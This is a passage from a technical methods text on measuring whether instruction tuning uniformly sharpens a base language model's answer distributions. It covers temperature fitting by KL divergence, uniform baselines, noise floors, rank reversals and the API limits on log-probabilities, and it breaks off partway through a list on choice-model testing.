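The largest change in wording is usually the chat template, which marks the user's text and the start of a tuned model's reply. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of five tuned models with and without the template on nine generation tasks. Output was more varied without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct named books, its diversity score was 1.49 with the template and 4.03 with the bare instruction. The difference persisted at high sampling temperatures. Replacing the special markers with meaningless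 ones increased variety only slightly, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that tuned models are most certain when they write as the assistant and when they read their own text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median next-token entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without a template. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Part of this gap must come from the texts themselves, since web pages may be harder to predict than an assistant's replies.

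A more controlled test used replies to the same 20 prompts from Llama and four other models. G. and Lindsey presented each reply as the assistant's words, as the user's words, or with no template. The tuned Llama had the lowest entropy on its own replies in all three formats, and lower still when they appeared in the assistant's turn. The base model's entropy was almost the same on Llama's replies as on other models', and the format made only a modest difference. These figures cover every token of ordinary replies rather than the options of a survey question, so they don't show how much a fitted temperature would change. But together with the results of Yun and colleagues, they make it likely that the same tuned model would need a higher temperature in a chat format than in a plain one.

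Researchers therefore have to choose between two imperfect comparisons. They can give both models the same plain completion prompt, ending with "Answer:", so that any difference comes from the change in the models' weights. But few people use a chat model this way, and the measured sharpening may be milder than what they encounter. Alternatively, researchers can give each model its native format, with a plain prompt for the base model and the chat template for the tuned one. This measures the tuned model as people use it, but combines the effect of tuning with the effect of the template.

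The best solution is to measure the tuned model with both the plain prompt and the chat template. Comparing its plain-prompt answers with the base model's shows the effect of tuning on the same prompt, and comparing its two sets of answers shows the effect of the template. For example, if the plain-prompt comparison gives a temperature of 2 and comparing each model in its native format gives 6, most of the apparent sharpening depends on the template.

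A compromise is to use the chat template but write the start of the assistant's reply, such as "If I had to select one of the options, my answer would be". This makes a letter more likely to come next, but it also imposes wording the model did not generate. G. and Lindsey found that the tuned model's entropy rose after an opening that conflicted with the topic it would otherwise have produced. A prefilled reply may therefore understate the effect of tuning, and researchers should treat it as a separate format.

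### When one opinion has several phrasings

Temperature can change which of two opinions is more probable when a model has more than one phrasing for them. In the earlier example, a base model had one stock phrase for supporting a policy and three for opposing it. Opposition led 60% to 40%, but cubing the phrases' probabilities raised support to 73%.

If tuning had exactly this effect, it would sharpen the phrasings uniformly, but a researcher who added up their probabilities first would see support and opposition switch ranks. The log-odds of support over opposition would go from −0.41 to 0.98, and no temperature can change their sign. Applying a temperature of 3 to the individual phrasings and then adding them up would recover the original 60% opposition and 40% support. The researcher therefore has to apply the temperature before adding, which is rarely practical for free text because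 a model can phrase an opinion in countless ways.

The same difficulty arises when a model reasons before it answers, since many chains of reasoning can lead to the same letter. Once a chain has reached an answer, that letter has nearly all the probability. Raising the temperature for the final token therefore has little effect, because most of the variety is in the chains.

Per-token temperature can also reverse the order of two single phrases, as Slocum and colleagues point out. Suppose phrase X starts with a token of probability 0.55 and continues with one of probability 0.6, giving 0.33 overall. Phrase Y starts with 0.45 and continues with 0.9, giving 0.41. If each step has only one alternative, a temperature of 0.25 applied token by token gives X a probability of 0.58 and Y only 0.31. X overtakes Y because the lower temperature increases the probability of X's first token without taking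 its weaker second token into account. Single-letter answers avoid all of these problems, provided that the model gives them directly.

### Very small probabilities

When a distribution is concentrated on one option, the result of raising the temperature depends on tiny probabilities that have almost no effect at ordinary temperatures. If one option has nearly all the probability, it could hardly matter to a user whether another has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. At a temperature of 5, however, the second option has about 6% as much probability as the first if it started at one in a million, and about 1.6% if it started at one in a billion.

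Many commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities list only the most likely tokens. OpenAI's gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues the top five. They assigned each missing option the smallest probability on the list or all the probability left over, whichever was smaller. This is a sensible upper bound, but the true probability may be far below it. If the rule assigns one in 100,000 to an option whose real probability is one in a billion, a temperature of 3 makes that option look more than 20 times as likely as it should. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top five often contained none of the answer letters until the researchers added an instruction to respond with a single letter.

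Rounding matters more for the base model than for the preference-tuned one. Many models run in a 16-bit number format that rounds raw scores between 16 and 32 to the nearest 0.125. An error of 0.125 hardly matters when the log-odds are 13, but it can turn an even split into 53% to 47%. Since base models' answers are often close to even, researchers should compute the final scores at higher precision.

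If an interface returns only text, the answer distribution can be estimated by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Suppose a tuned model gives the same answer 100 times out of 100. With 95% confidence, all the other answers together have a probability of no more than about 3%, so the log-odds in favour of the leading answer are at least 3.5, but they could equally be 10 or 30. If the base log-odds are 0.5, every slope from 7 upwards fits the data. The samples also don't show which of the other answers is second, so they can't be used to test whether tuning preserved the order.

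Such unanimity is common. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 draws, even though the draws covered two option orders. Unanimity can also hide position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests of every answer order on four commercial models, which detected position bias only on tasks where accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, the models were right so often that reordering the options rarely changed the answer.

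### What current interfaces allow

As of October 2026, the leading companies' interfaces have become less suitable for this test. Google once offered log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives, a feature it introduced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation states that the model also ignores any custom temperature. Google tells developers who move to its latest Flash models to remove prefilled replies, which rules out the compromise format described above.

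Anthropic's newer models have no adjustable temperature either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* has the same notice for Claude Sonnet 5.

At OpenAI, access to log-probabilities and temperature depends on whether the model reasons before answering. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report an error stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. According to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none", which is its default. GPT-5.4 allows temperature and log-probabilities only at that setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* still lists "none" as an option but gives medium as the default,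 and does not mention log-probabilities or temperature. Where "none" works, it provides the single-token answers that the formula requires.

Open-weight models avoid these limits. For families such as Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, researchers can download both the base model and its tuned versions, run them on identical prompts and read the score of every token. However, the results describe only those models, and tuning may have changed the most widely used assistants in other ways.

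## Choosing and fitting the temperature

After obtaining the option probabilities of a base model and its tuned version, researchers must choose a temperature for the tuned one. Some studies raise it by a fixed amount and see what changes. Others raise it until the tuned model's answers are as spread out as the base model's. A third approach is to search for the temperature that brings the two sets of distributions closest together, and this is the only one of the three that tests whether tuning sharpened the base model's distributions uniformly.

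An earlier example shows how much the choice matters. A base model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Tuning changes these to 0.17, 0.78 and 0.05, making B the most likely option. The last column gives the KL divergence of the base distribution from the heated one, in nats.

| Choice of temperature | T | Heated distribution | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | (0.17, 0.78, 0.05) | 0.533 |
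| Fixed increase | 2 | (0.27, 0.58, 0.15) | 0.169 |
| Equal entropy | 3 | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) | 0.102 |
| Smallest KL divergence | 11 | (0.33, 0.38, 0.29) | 0.064 |
| Uniform baseline | infinite | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.069 |

Matching the base model's entropy gives a temperature of 3, the same as if tuning had simply cubed the base probabilities. But at that temperature the tuned model is a worse match for the base model than the uniform baseline, which uses no information about the tuned model. The best temperature is about 11, where the tuned model's distribution is almost flat and barely beats the baseline. Raising the temperature therefore can't recover the base model's opinions here.

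Raising the temperature by a fixed amount is useful for describing what people will see at that setting. But it is a weak test of whether temperature scaling can produce a match, because a mismatch at a temperature of 2 doesn't rule out a good match at 4.

### From correct answers to the base model's answers

The usual reference for fitting a temperature is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), which is about classifiers rather than opinions. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, describe the method. The researcher takes n questions with known answers and chooses the T that minimises

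−(1/n) Σ_k log q_k,T(y_k)

where y_k is the correct answer to question k and q_k,T is the model's distribution for that question at temperature T. Accuracy stays the same, because the leading option doesn't change.

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the base model's distribution p_k takes its place:

−(1/n) Σ_k Σ_i p_k(i) log q_k,T(i)

The cross-entropy loss is the average KL divergence of the base model's distributions from the tuned model's temperature-scaled ones, plus the base model's average entropy. The entropy doesn't depend on T, so the T that minimises the loss also minimises the divergence. When the base model returns only text, its sampled answers can serve as the "correct" labels, which gives the same loss on average.

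In the original method, a temperature above 1 shows that the model was more confident than its accuracy justified. When the temperature is fitted to match the base model instead, a value above 1 shows only that the tuned model's answers are more concentrated than the base model's, regardless of which model is more reasonable. A temperature published for calibrating a model on factual questions therefore cannot replace one fitted to the base model's opinions.

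### The condition at the best temperature

Write p for the base distribution on one question, q for the tuned one, and b for 1/T. The heated distribution is h(i) = q(i)^b / Σ_j q(j)^b, and its KL divergence from the base distribution expands to

KL(p‖h) = Σ_i p(i) log p(i) − b Σ_i p(i) log q(i) + log Σ_j q(j)^b

The first term doesn't contain b. Differentiating the other two gives

dKL/db = Σ_i h(i) log q(i) − Σ_i p(i) log q(i)

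At the best temperature, the tuned model's original log-probability has the same expected value under the base distribution as under the tuned model's temperature-scaled distribution. If several questions share a temperature, these expected values have to be equal only on average across the questions.

Suppose a base model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and tuning cubes and renormalizes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. All answers are scored by their log-probability under the tuned model at temperature 1. The tuned model's answers average −0.64, and the base model's average −1.26 because it chooses unlikely options more often. Raising the tuned model's sampling temperature lowers the average for its answers, which reaches −1.26 at a temperature of 3.

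The second derivative is the variance of log q(i) under the heated distribution. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in 1/T, and a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The minimum is unique unless the tuned model gives all the options equal probability on every question.

Sometimes the best temperature is infinite. If the base model is split 20% to 80% and the tuned model 90% to 10%, heating the tuned model can bring it no closer than 50% to 50%. This happens whenever the base model favours options to which the tuned model gives below-average probability. A computer search will then return the upper limit of its range, and the researcher should report that no finite temperature gives the best fit.

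The optimum also has a useful connection with entropy. Putting the condition back into the expansion gives

KL(p‖h) = entropy of h − entropy of p

After a KL fit, the heated model's entropy exceeds the base model's by exactly the remaining KL divergence, so the two entropies are equal only if the fit is perfect. When several questions share one temperature, the same relation holds for the average entropies and the average divergence.

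These results lead to a simple procedure:

1. Record the log-probability of every option in both models, averaging over answer orders in the same way for each.
2. Divide the questions into a fitting set and a test set.
3. Set the limits for b at 0 and 1, and calculate the heated distributions for the fitting questions at the midpoint.
4. Calculate the tuned model's average log-probability under the heated distributions and under the base ones. If the heated average is higher, b is too large, so make the midpoint the new upper limit. Otherwise make it the new lower limit.
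5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 20 times with the new limits, then take T = 1/b.
6. Calculate the average KL divergence on the test questions at this temperature, at a temperature of 1, and for the uniform baseline.
7. Refit the temperature on several hundred random resamples of the fitting questions, drawn with replacement, to see how much it varies.

If b ends at 1, the tuned model may be less concentrated than the base model, and the search needs a higher upper limit.

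### Why matching entropy proves nothing

As the temperature rises from near zero to infinity, a distribution's entropy rises continuously from zero to its maximum. Some temperature will therefore give a tuned model the same entropy as its base model, whichever options the two models favour. There are minor exceptions when two options tie for the highest probability, which keeps the entropy at 1 bit or more, or when some options have a probability of exactly zero, which lowers the maximum.

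An entropy match can't serve as a test, because entropy doesn't depend on which option holds the probability, and the two models' entropies can match even when they put the most probability on different options. The KL condition compares the models on each option by multiplying the base model's probability for that option by the tuned model's log-probability for it.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compares how three families of open models continue short pieces of ordinary text with the continuations in their training data. It measures diversity using an entropy that counts similar continuations as partly the same. With ordinary sampling, OLMo produced the equivalent of about 297 distinct continuations, compared with 339 in the training data.

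A temperature of about 1.9 roughly closed the gap in variety, but some of the output's variety was unlike the training text. At that temperature, 7% of the model's output fell outside the estimated range of the training continuations. The output was also harder for a separate language model to predict than the training text, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.94 compared with 4.68.

Wu and Farnia instead recommend reweighting a set of generated continuations, which kept 98% of the output within range. The reweighted set had a negative log-likelihood of 3.71, which they count as an improvement because lower values indicate more predictable text. However, 3.71 is further from the training data's value of 4.68 than the heated model's value is. The experiment supports the general point about entropy, but it does not show how survey answers would behave, because it used training text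 as its target and applied the temperature to each token.

Matching entropy can still be useful as a control. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These models solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when both were given many attempts. One possible explanation was that training had lowered the models' entropy, so their attempts varied less.

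To test whether lower entropy explained the gap between the trained model and its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy approximately matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On one set of competition problems this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model then did slightly better over repeated attempts but still fell short of the base model, so lower entropy explained only part of the gap. Matching entropy served only to rule out one explanation, and the evidence came from counting the problems solved afterwards. A study of opinions could likewise equalise entropy and then compare which options rank highest.

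### One temperature for how many questions?

Suppose a base model is split 60% to 40% on one yes-or-no question and 80% to 20% on another, and its tuned version is split 90% to 10% on both. Fitting a separate temperature to each question recovers the base model's answers exactly. The temperature is 5.4 for the first question, where tuning raised the log-odds from 0.41 to 2.20, but only 1.6 for the second, where tuning raised them from 1.39 to 2.20.

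No single temperature fits both questions, because the tuned model gives the same distribution on each and any temperature changes them identically. The shared temperature with the smallest KL divergence is 2.6, which gives a 70% to 30% split on both questions. That overstates the base model's preference on the first question and understates it on the second.

The separate fits mean so little because each added temperature leaves fewer independent values to test the fit. A question with four options has three independent log-odds, so 100 such questions have 300. One temperature for the whole model uses up one of these and leaves 299 to test the fit. One temperature for each of ten topics leaves 290, and one for each question leaves 200. But 100 two-option questions have only 100 log-odds, so a separate temperature for each leaves none. Such a fit can still fail, but only where the tuned model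 has reversed the order of the options or where one of the models is evenly split.

The typicality-bias theory predicts one temperature for the whole model. Fitting a separate temperature for each topic tests a weaker hypothesis, that tuning sharpened opinions on some subjects more than on others. This is plausible if, for instance, raters saw many political questions and few about the economy. Researchers should define the topics before they see the results, because otherwise they can keep regrouping questions until each group happens to fit.

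A shared temperature can also hide large errors, because the condition at the optimum applies only to averages. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) demonstrates the equivalent problem for factual confidence, using a simulated model whose log-odds were too high by 1 on one group of questions, too low by 1 on another and correct on a third. The model appeared almost perfectly calibrated overall because the errors cancelled out. In the paper's tests of twelve language models on four benchmarks, calibration often varied with the type of question, though in some cases the bias was much the same throughout. Listing the remaining error by topic would show whether a fitted temperature has the same problem.

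Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, fitted a separate temperature for each model on each subset of test items, such as eighth-grade history. They gave 18 instruction-tuned models 1,053 multiple-choice items in reading, history and economics. They averaged over four orders of the options and chose the temperatures that minimised the KL divergence between the models' option probabilities and the shares of students who chose each answer. Larger models needed higher temperatures because they gave almost all their probability to one option.

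Fitting a separate temperature for each subset made sense because different students took each test, and fourth-graders may disagree with one another more than eighth-graders do. This reason doesn't apply to a comparison with a base model, because the same base model answers every question.

Säuberli and colleagues also used a demanding baseline that always gave the correct answer one fixed probability and divided the rest equally among the wrong answers. They fitted a temperature for this baseline too. Only a few very large models beat it significantly, and only on one subset, even though the researchers fitted and evaluated on the same items. They describe their results as an upper bound for that reason. The models could identify the correct answer, but raising their temperature didn't reveal which wrong answers would tempt students.

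A similar baseline for opinions would give the tuned model's leading option one fixed probability on every question and divide the rest equally among the other options. If the temperature-scaled model can't beat this baseline, we can learn little about the base model from its ranking of the other options.

More flexible methods choose a new temperature for every prediction. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small added network predicts a temperature for each next token from the chat model's internal state. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the possible next tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the method reduced the average gap between Llama-2-7b-Chat's confidence and its accuracy from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature reduced it only to 0.270.

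Most of this improvement came from the loss used to train the network, so it is not strong evidence that the amount of sharpening varies a great deal from one question to another. Xie and colleagues used a loss that pushes the probabilities towards uniform whenever the model's first choice is wrong. With the ordinary loss that they used for the single temperature, the adaptive method reached only 0.226. So about 0.04 of the improvement over a single temperature came from letting the temperature vary, and about 0.10 from the new loss.

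An adaptive temperature could follow the base model's opinions more closely than a shared one, but a good fit would not support uniform sharpening, which requires the same power on every question. If temperatures predicted from question content work better on new questions than a single temperature, the strength of the sharpening varies systematically.

### Total variation and cooling the base model

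Instead of KL divergence, a researcher could minimise total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to make them equal. Total variation is easier to interpret, but it can leave the temperature undetermined. In the two-question example, every temperature from 1.6 to 5.4 gives the same total error, because changing the temperature within that range improves the fit on one question by as much as it worsens the fit on the other. Total variation also isn't generally convex in 1/T, so the researcher should try a range of temperatures instead of using the search described above.

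Very small probabilities affect the fitted temperature less under total variation than under KL divergence. Suppose the base distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the tuned model gives the first option a probability of 90%, the second just under 10%, and the third a probability of one in 100,000. The temperature that brings the tuned distribution closest to the base distribution is 6.2 by KL divergence and 4.3 by total variation. If the third option's probability were one in ten million, the KL temperature would rise to 9.0, but the total variation temperature would rise only to 4.8.

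KL divergence makes better use of small probabilities when the researcher can measure them exactly, as with open-weight models. Total variation is safer when an interface lists only the most likely tokens. If the researcher estimates the tuned probabilities by counting sampled answers, an option that never appeared gets an estimated probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite at every temperature if the base model gives that option any probability.

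Researchers can also leave the tuned model alone and cool the base model until it resembles the tuned one. The two approaches agree if uniform sharpening holds exactly, but otherwise they can differ. In the two-question example, heating the tuned model by the best shared temperature implies that tuning raised the base probabilities to the power of 2.6. Cooling the base model gives a power of 2.2, which turns its answers into 71% to 29% and 96% to 4%, while the tuned model's answers are 90% to 10% on both questions.

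When the base model's answers are close to uniform, cooling the base model shows a poor match more clearly than heating the tuned model, because almost any model comes close to a near-uniform target if heated enough. In the example at the start of this section, where tuning moved B into the lead, heating the tuned model leaves a KL divergence of only 0.064, while cooling the base model leaves 0.45. Both are only slightly better than the uniform baseline for their own target, so both indicate a poor fit, but someone who saw only the 0.064 might think the fit was good.

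Cooling magnifies errors in the base model's log-odds. At a power of 3, a rounding error of 0.125 becomes 0.375. Heating tests more directly whether temperature recovers the base model's opinions, and cooling is a useful check on it.

### Testing on other questions

A single temperature fitted to several hundred questions is unlikely to overfit much. Held-out questions are still necessary to test whether sharpening is uniform, because if it is, the same temperature should work on questions that weren't used to fit it.

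Jin and colleagues show how badly a temperature can transfer in factual calibration. They tested four tuned models on multiple-choice questions. When they fitted the temperature to questions of the same kind, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. When they fitted it to Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, the results were much less consistent:

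| Model | No scaling | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

For two of the four models, the transferred temperature gave worse results than no temperature scaling. This may be partly because the format changed from open-ended responses to lettered options, so a temperature might transfer better between two sets of survey questions in the same format. The result is still a good reason to hold out whole topics as well as random questions. Pew surveys often contain groups of nearly identical items, and a random split can put items from the same group in both the fitting and test sets, which makes the test too easy.

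A temperature fitted separately to each question cannot be used to predict answers to new questions, since each would need its own temperature. Researchers can test it only on another form of the same question, for example by fitting it to one wording and applying it to a paraphrase. If it fails on the paraphrase, it reflected the wording of the prompt rather than the model's opinion.

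## Telling uniform sharpening from changed preferences

A search for the best temperature always returns a value, even when tuning has changed which opinions a model favours. To judge whether sharpening explains the difference between the two models, researchers need to check how much of the difference remains at that temperature and what form it takes.

An unchanged order of options doesn't prove that tuning sharpened the distribution uniformly. Suppose a base model gives options A, B and C the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its tuned version gives them (0.80, 0.19, 0.01). Both models rank the options A, B, C. The log-odds of A over B rose from 0.51 to 1.44, which a temperature of 2.8 would undo. The log-odds of A over C rose from 0.92 to 4.38, which would take a temperature of 4.8 to undo. No single temperature undoes both changes, so this isn't uniform sharpening.

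The two distributions can still be brought close together. A temperature of 4.7 minimizes the KL divergence, leaving only 0.005 nats, and turns the tuned distribution into (0.47, 0.35, 0.18). Whether the remaining difference matters depends on how much the base model's answers vary from one prompt to another.

### Scoring against the uniform baseline

Now suppose tuning produced (0.15, 0.80, 0.05), so that B leads. The KL divergence of the base distribution from the tuned one is 0.585. The best temperature is about 14, which reduces the divergence to 0.066. A researcher could truthfully report that temperature scaling removed 89% of the difference between the models.

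But the heated distribution is (0.33, 0.37, 0.30), and B still has the highest probability. The uniform baseline has a divergence of 0.069. Flattening alone would therefore have removed 88% of the difference, and the tuned model's preferences contributed almost nothing to the match.

*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) describes the same mechanism in classifiers. When a classifier's first choice is wrong, fitting the temperature can reduce the loss only by flattening the distribution. The resulting temperatures can be very high. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the temperature that best corrected a model's stated confidence on medical questions was about 47.9, which compressed all confidences between 0 and 1 into the range from 0.38 to 0.62.

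The percentage reduction also grows as the tuned model favours the wrong option more strongly. If tuning had produced (0.001, 0.998, 0.001), the divergence before scaling would be 3.81 and the best temperature would be infinite. Scaling would reduce the divergence by 98%, entirely by flattening the tuned model's distribution.

A better score compares the fit with the uniform baseline:

recovery = 1 − (KL divergence at the fitted temperature) / (KL divergence of the uniform baseline)

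It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a fit no better than equal probabilities. The table applies both measures to the same base distribution, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Tuned distribution | Best T | KL before | KL after | Reduction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.78, 0.17, 0.05) | 3 | 0.227 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) | 4.7 | 0.501 | 0.005 | 99% | 93% |
| (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) | 14 | 0.585 | 0.066 | 89% | 5% |

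With many questions, the researcher should average each of the two divergences across questions before dividing. Averaging the separate ratios would give great weight to questions on which the base model is almost evenly split, because their denominators are close to zero. Recovery can be negative on held-out questions, because a temperature fitted to other questions may do worse there than equal probabilities.

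The uniform baseline matters most when the base model's answers are nearly uniform, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found to be the case after averaging over answer orders. If the base distribution were (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), the uniform baseline would diverge from it by only 0.002. Flattening the tuned model that favours B would then remove 99.7% of its difference from the base model.

Some base models are this close to uniform, at least on arbitrary choices. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the exact probabilities that 15 base models and their tuned versions gave to each number when choosing one. With 30 numbers available, the base OLMo-2-7B gave its most likely number 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for an even split. Tuning moved all 15 models away from uniform. Gemma-3-4b's total variation distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the largest possible. A high enough temperature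 would flatten the tuned Gemma's distribution to within about 0.135 of its base model's, whichever number the tuned model favoured.

Comparisons with human answers have a similar weakness. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's responses, found that base models were generally more accurate on questions where people disagreed, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agreed. A model that spread its probability almost evenly across the options on every question would show the first pattern even if it had learned nothing about people's opinions. Total variation distance alone can't distinguish such a model from one that has learned how opinions divide.

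### The noise floor

Perfect recovery is too strict a standard, because a base model's own answers shift when the wording or the order of the options changes. The researcher can measure this prompt noise by paraphrasing each question, running the base model again, and calculating the KL divergence between its two sets of answers. If paraphrasing moves the base model from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.34, 0.21), the divergence is 0.005, the same as the residual in the example where the order stayed the same. On that evidence, the heated tuned model differs from the base model no more than the base model's answers differ between paraphrases.

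A fair report therefore gives four average divergences from the base model's answers, all on the same held-out questions:

- the tuned model at a temperature of 1
- the uniform baseline
- the tuned model at the fitted temperature
- the base model on reworded questions, which is the noise floor

If the fitted score is close to the noise floor and far below the uniform score, temperature scaling has recovered the base model's opinions about as well as the noise allows. If the fitted score is close to the uniform score, the apparent recovery comes mostly from flattening the tuned model's distribution. If the noise floor is itself close to the uniform score, the base model's preferences are too weak or too unstable for the test to work.

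The comparison slightly favors the temperature fit because the base and tuned models are usually given the same wording, and a quirk of that wording may affect both in the same way. This lowers the fitted score but not the noise floor. To correct for this, the researcher can give the tuned model the reworded questions too and compare its temperature-scaled answers with the base model's answers to the originals, so that both scores involve a change of wording.

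### Plotting the log-odds

Each two-option question can be plotted as a point, with the base model's log-odds on the horizontal axis and the tuned model's on the vertical axis, to show what kind of difference remains. Under uniform sharpening, every point lies on a straight line through the origin whose slope is the temperature. Each point's vertical distance from this line is the remainder in the slope-and-remainder equation.

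The log-odds should have the same direction for every question, for example support over opposition. A line that crosses the vertical axis above zero then means tuning pushed answers towards support in general. If the direction varies arbitrarily between questions, such a push can cancel out. Points in the upper left and lower right quarters of the plot are rank reversals, since the log-odds there have opposite signs in the two models.

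With more than two options, the researcher can take the log-probability of each option and subtract the average for that question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses these centred log-probabilities to test whether reinforcement learning only sharpened a small fine-tuned model. It raises the fine-tuned model's distributions to a single fitted power and measures how far they still diverge from those of the reinforcement-trained model. It also regresses the reinforcement-trained model's centred log-probabilities on the fine-tuned model's. The slope estimates the sharpening, and R², the share of variation the line explains, measures how well pure scaling describes the change.

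In the example where the order stayed the same, the regression gives a slope of 4.7 and an R² of 0.93. When B takes the lead, with (0.15, 0.80, 0.05), the slope is 1.0 and R² is 0.11. A slope of 1 would suggest that tuning did not sharpen the distribution, but the KL fit for the same distributions gave a temperature of 14. Raising the tuned model's temperature is roughly like regressing the base values on the tuned ones, and the two regressions imply the same temperature only if the points lie close to a line. A large gap between the two estimates therefore suggests that neither describes the change.

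Noise in the base model's measured log-odds also flattens the slope. If half their variance is noise that doesn't affect the tuned model, the slope comes out at half its true value, and a power of 4 looks like a power of 2. Comparing the base model's log-odds under two wordings shows how large this problem is. Very small probabilities can distort the slope too, because a regression gives every option the same weight. An option with a probability of one in a billion can tilt the line even though the base model would hardly ever choose it. The KL fit is less sensitive to such an option because it weights the tuned log-probabilities by the base model's probabilities.

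### Counting rank reversals

Temperature scaling cannot change how a model ranks the answers to a question, so changes in rank can be measured without fitting a temperature. The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the two models have the same most likely answer.

This share can be low. *SupportCal* (2026), a paper on calibrating tuned models, compared tuned models with their own base models on factual questions. The median rate at which the two chose different options was 28.9% on MedMCQA (medicine) and 46.7% on MathQA (mathematics). Some of these changes may be corrections of the base model's mistakes, which have no equivalent in questions of opinion. Others may mean very little, because a base model that gives two options 34% and 33% could change its first choice after a trivial edit to the prompt, such as moving a comma.

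To exclude such cases, the researcher should count a reversal only if the lead is larger than the prompt noise in both models. If rewording a question typically changes the base model's log-odds by 0.2, a cautious rule would ignore any lead smaller than twice that (0.4), or about 60% to 40% between two options. Applying the same rule to the base model's answers to two wordings gives an estimate of how many reversals to expect from noise alone. If the tuned model reverses many more pairs than that, tuning has changed preferences, even if the average divergence fits well.

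Questions with reversals also distort the fitted temperature. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates a tuned model by matching its confidence to that of its pre-trained version. Questions on which the two models disagreed drove the temperature too high, so the method fits only the questions on which they agree. This makes sense for calibration, but leaving the questions on which the models disagree out of the results of a uniform sharpening test would remove the main evidence against the hypothesis. A researcher can fit the temperature on questions where the models agree to estimate how much tuning sharpened the answers to them, but the held-out score must include every question.

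If there are few reversals but the residual is still large, tuning may have sharpened the answer distributions for some questions more than others. Fitting a separate temperature to each question gives a lower limit on the residual. When *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) matched a Llama model to known answer distributions, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 without scaling, 0.17 with one shared temperature and 0.11 with a temperature for each question. Separate temperatures overfit, so only a test with temperatures chosen by topic could show how much of the improvement from 0.17 to 0.11 is real.

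### Uncertainty in the results

All of these measures depend on which questions the survey includes. Bootstrap resampling can show how much each one varies, as it does for the fitted temperature. The resampling should keep all the options and wordings of a question together, along with any nearly identical questions. Otherwise the results will look more certain than they are.

Resampling takes little computation because, once each question has a score at every temperature, each resample only requires averaging the scores again and finding the temperature with the lowest average. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide to calibration, scores items over a grid of temperatures and calculates 95% intervals from 300 resamples. Only seven or eight of those resamples lie beyond each end of an interval, so a few thousand would give steadier limits.

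The most useful interval is the one for the difference between the fitted score and the uniform baseline. If it includes zero, the data don't show that the tuned model's preferences help to recover the base model's. If the interval for the difference between the fitted score and the noise floor includes zero, the data are consistent with uniform sharpening, although with few questions they may also be consistent with many other explanations.

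### The same problem in choice modelling

Market researchers have faced this problem for decades. They often ask people to choose between products, then fit a multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing a product is proportional to the exponential of its utility. When people choose less consistently, all their estimated utilities are smaller, just as a higher temperature shrinks all of a language model's log-odds. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, pointed out that two groups with identical preferences will therefore get different estimates if one chooses less consistently. They proposed a test for differences in preferences that allows for the difference in scale.

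Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing*, a textbook chapter from a company that sells survey software, sets out the procedure. The researcher fits four models and records the log-likelihood of each, which measures how well it predicts the choices:

1. a model of the first group alone, with log-likelihood L1
2. a model of the second group alone, with log-likelihood L2
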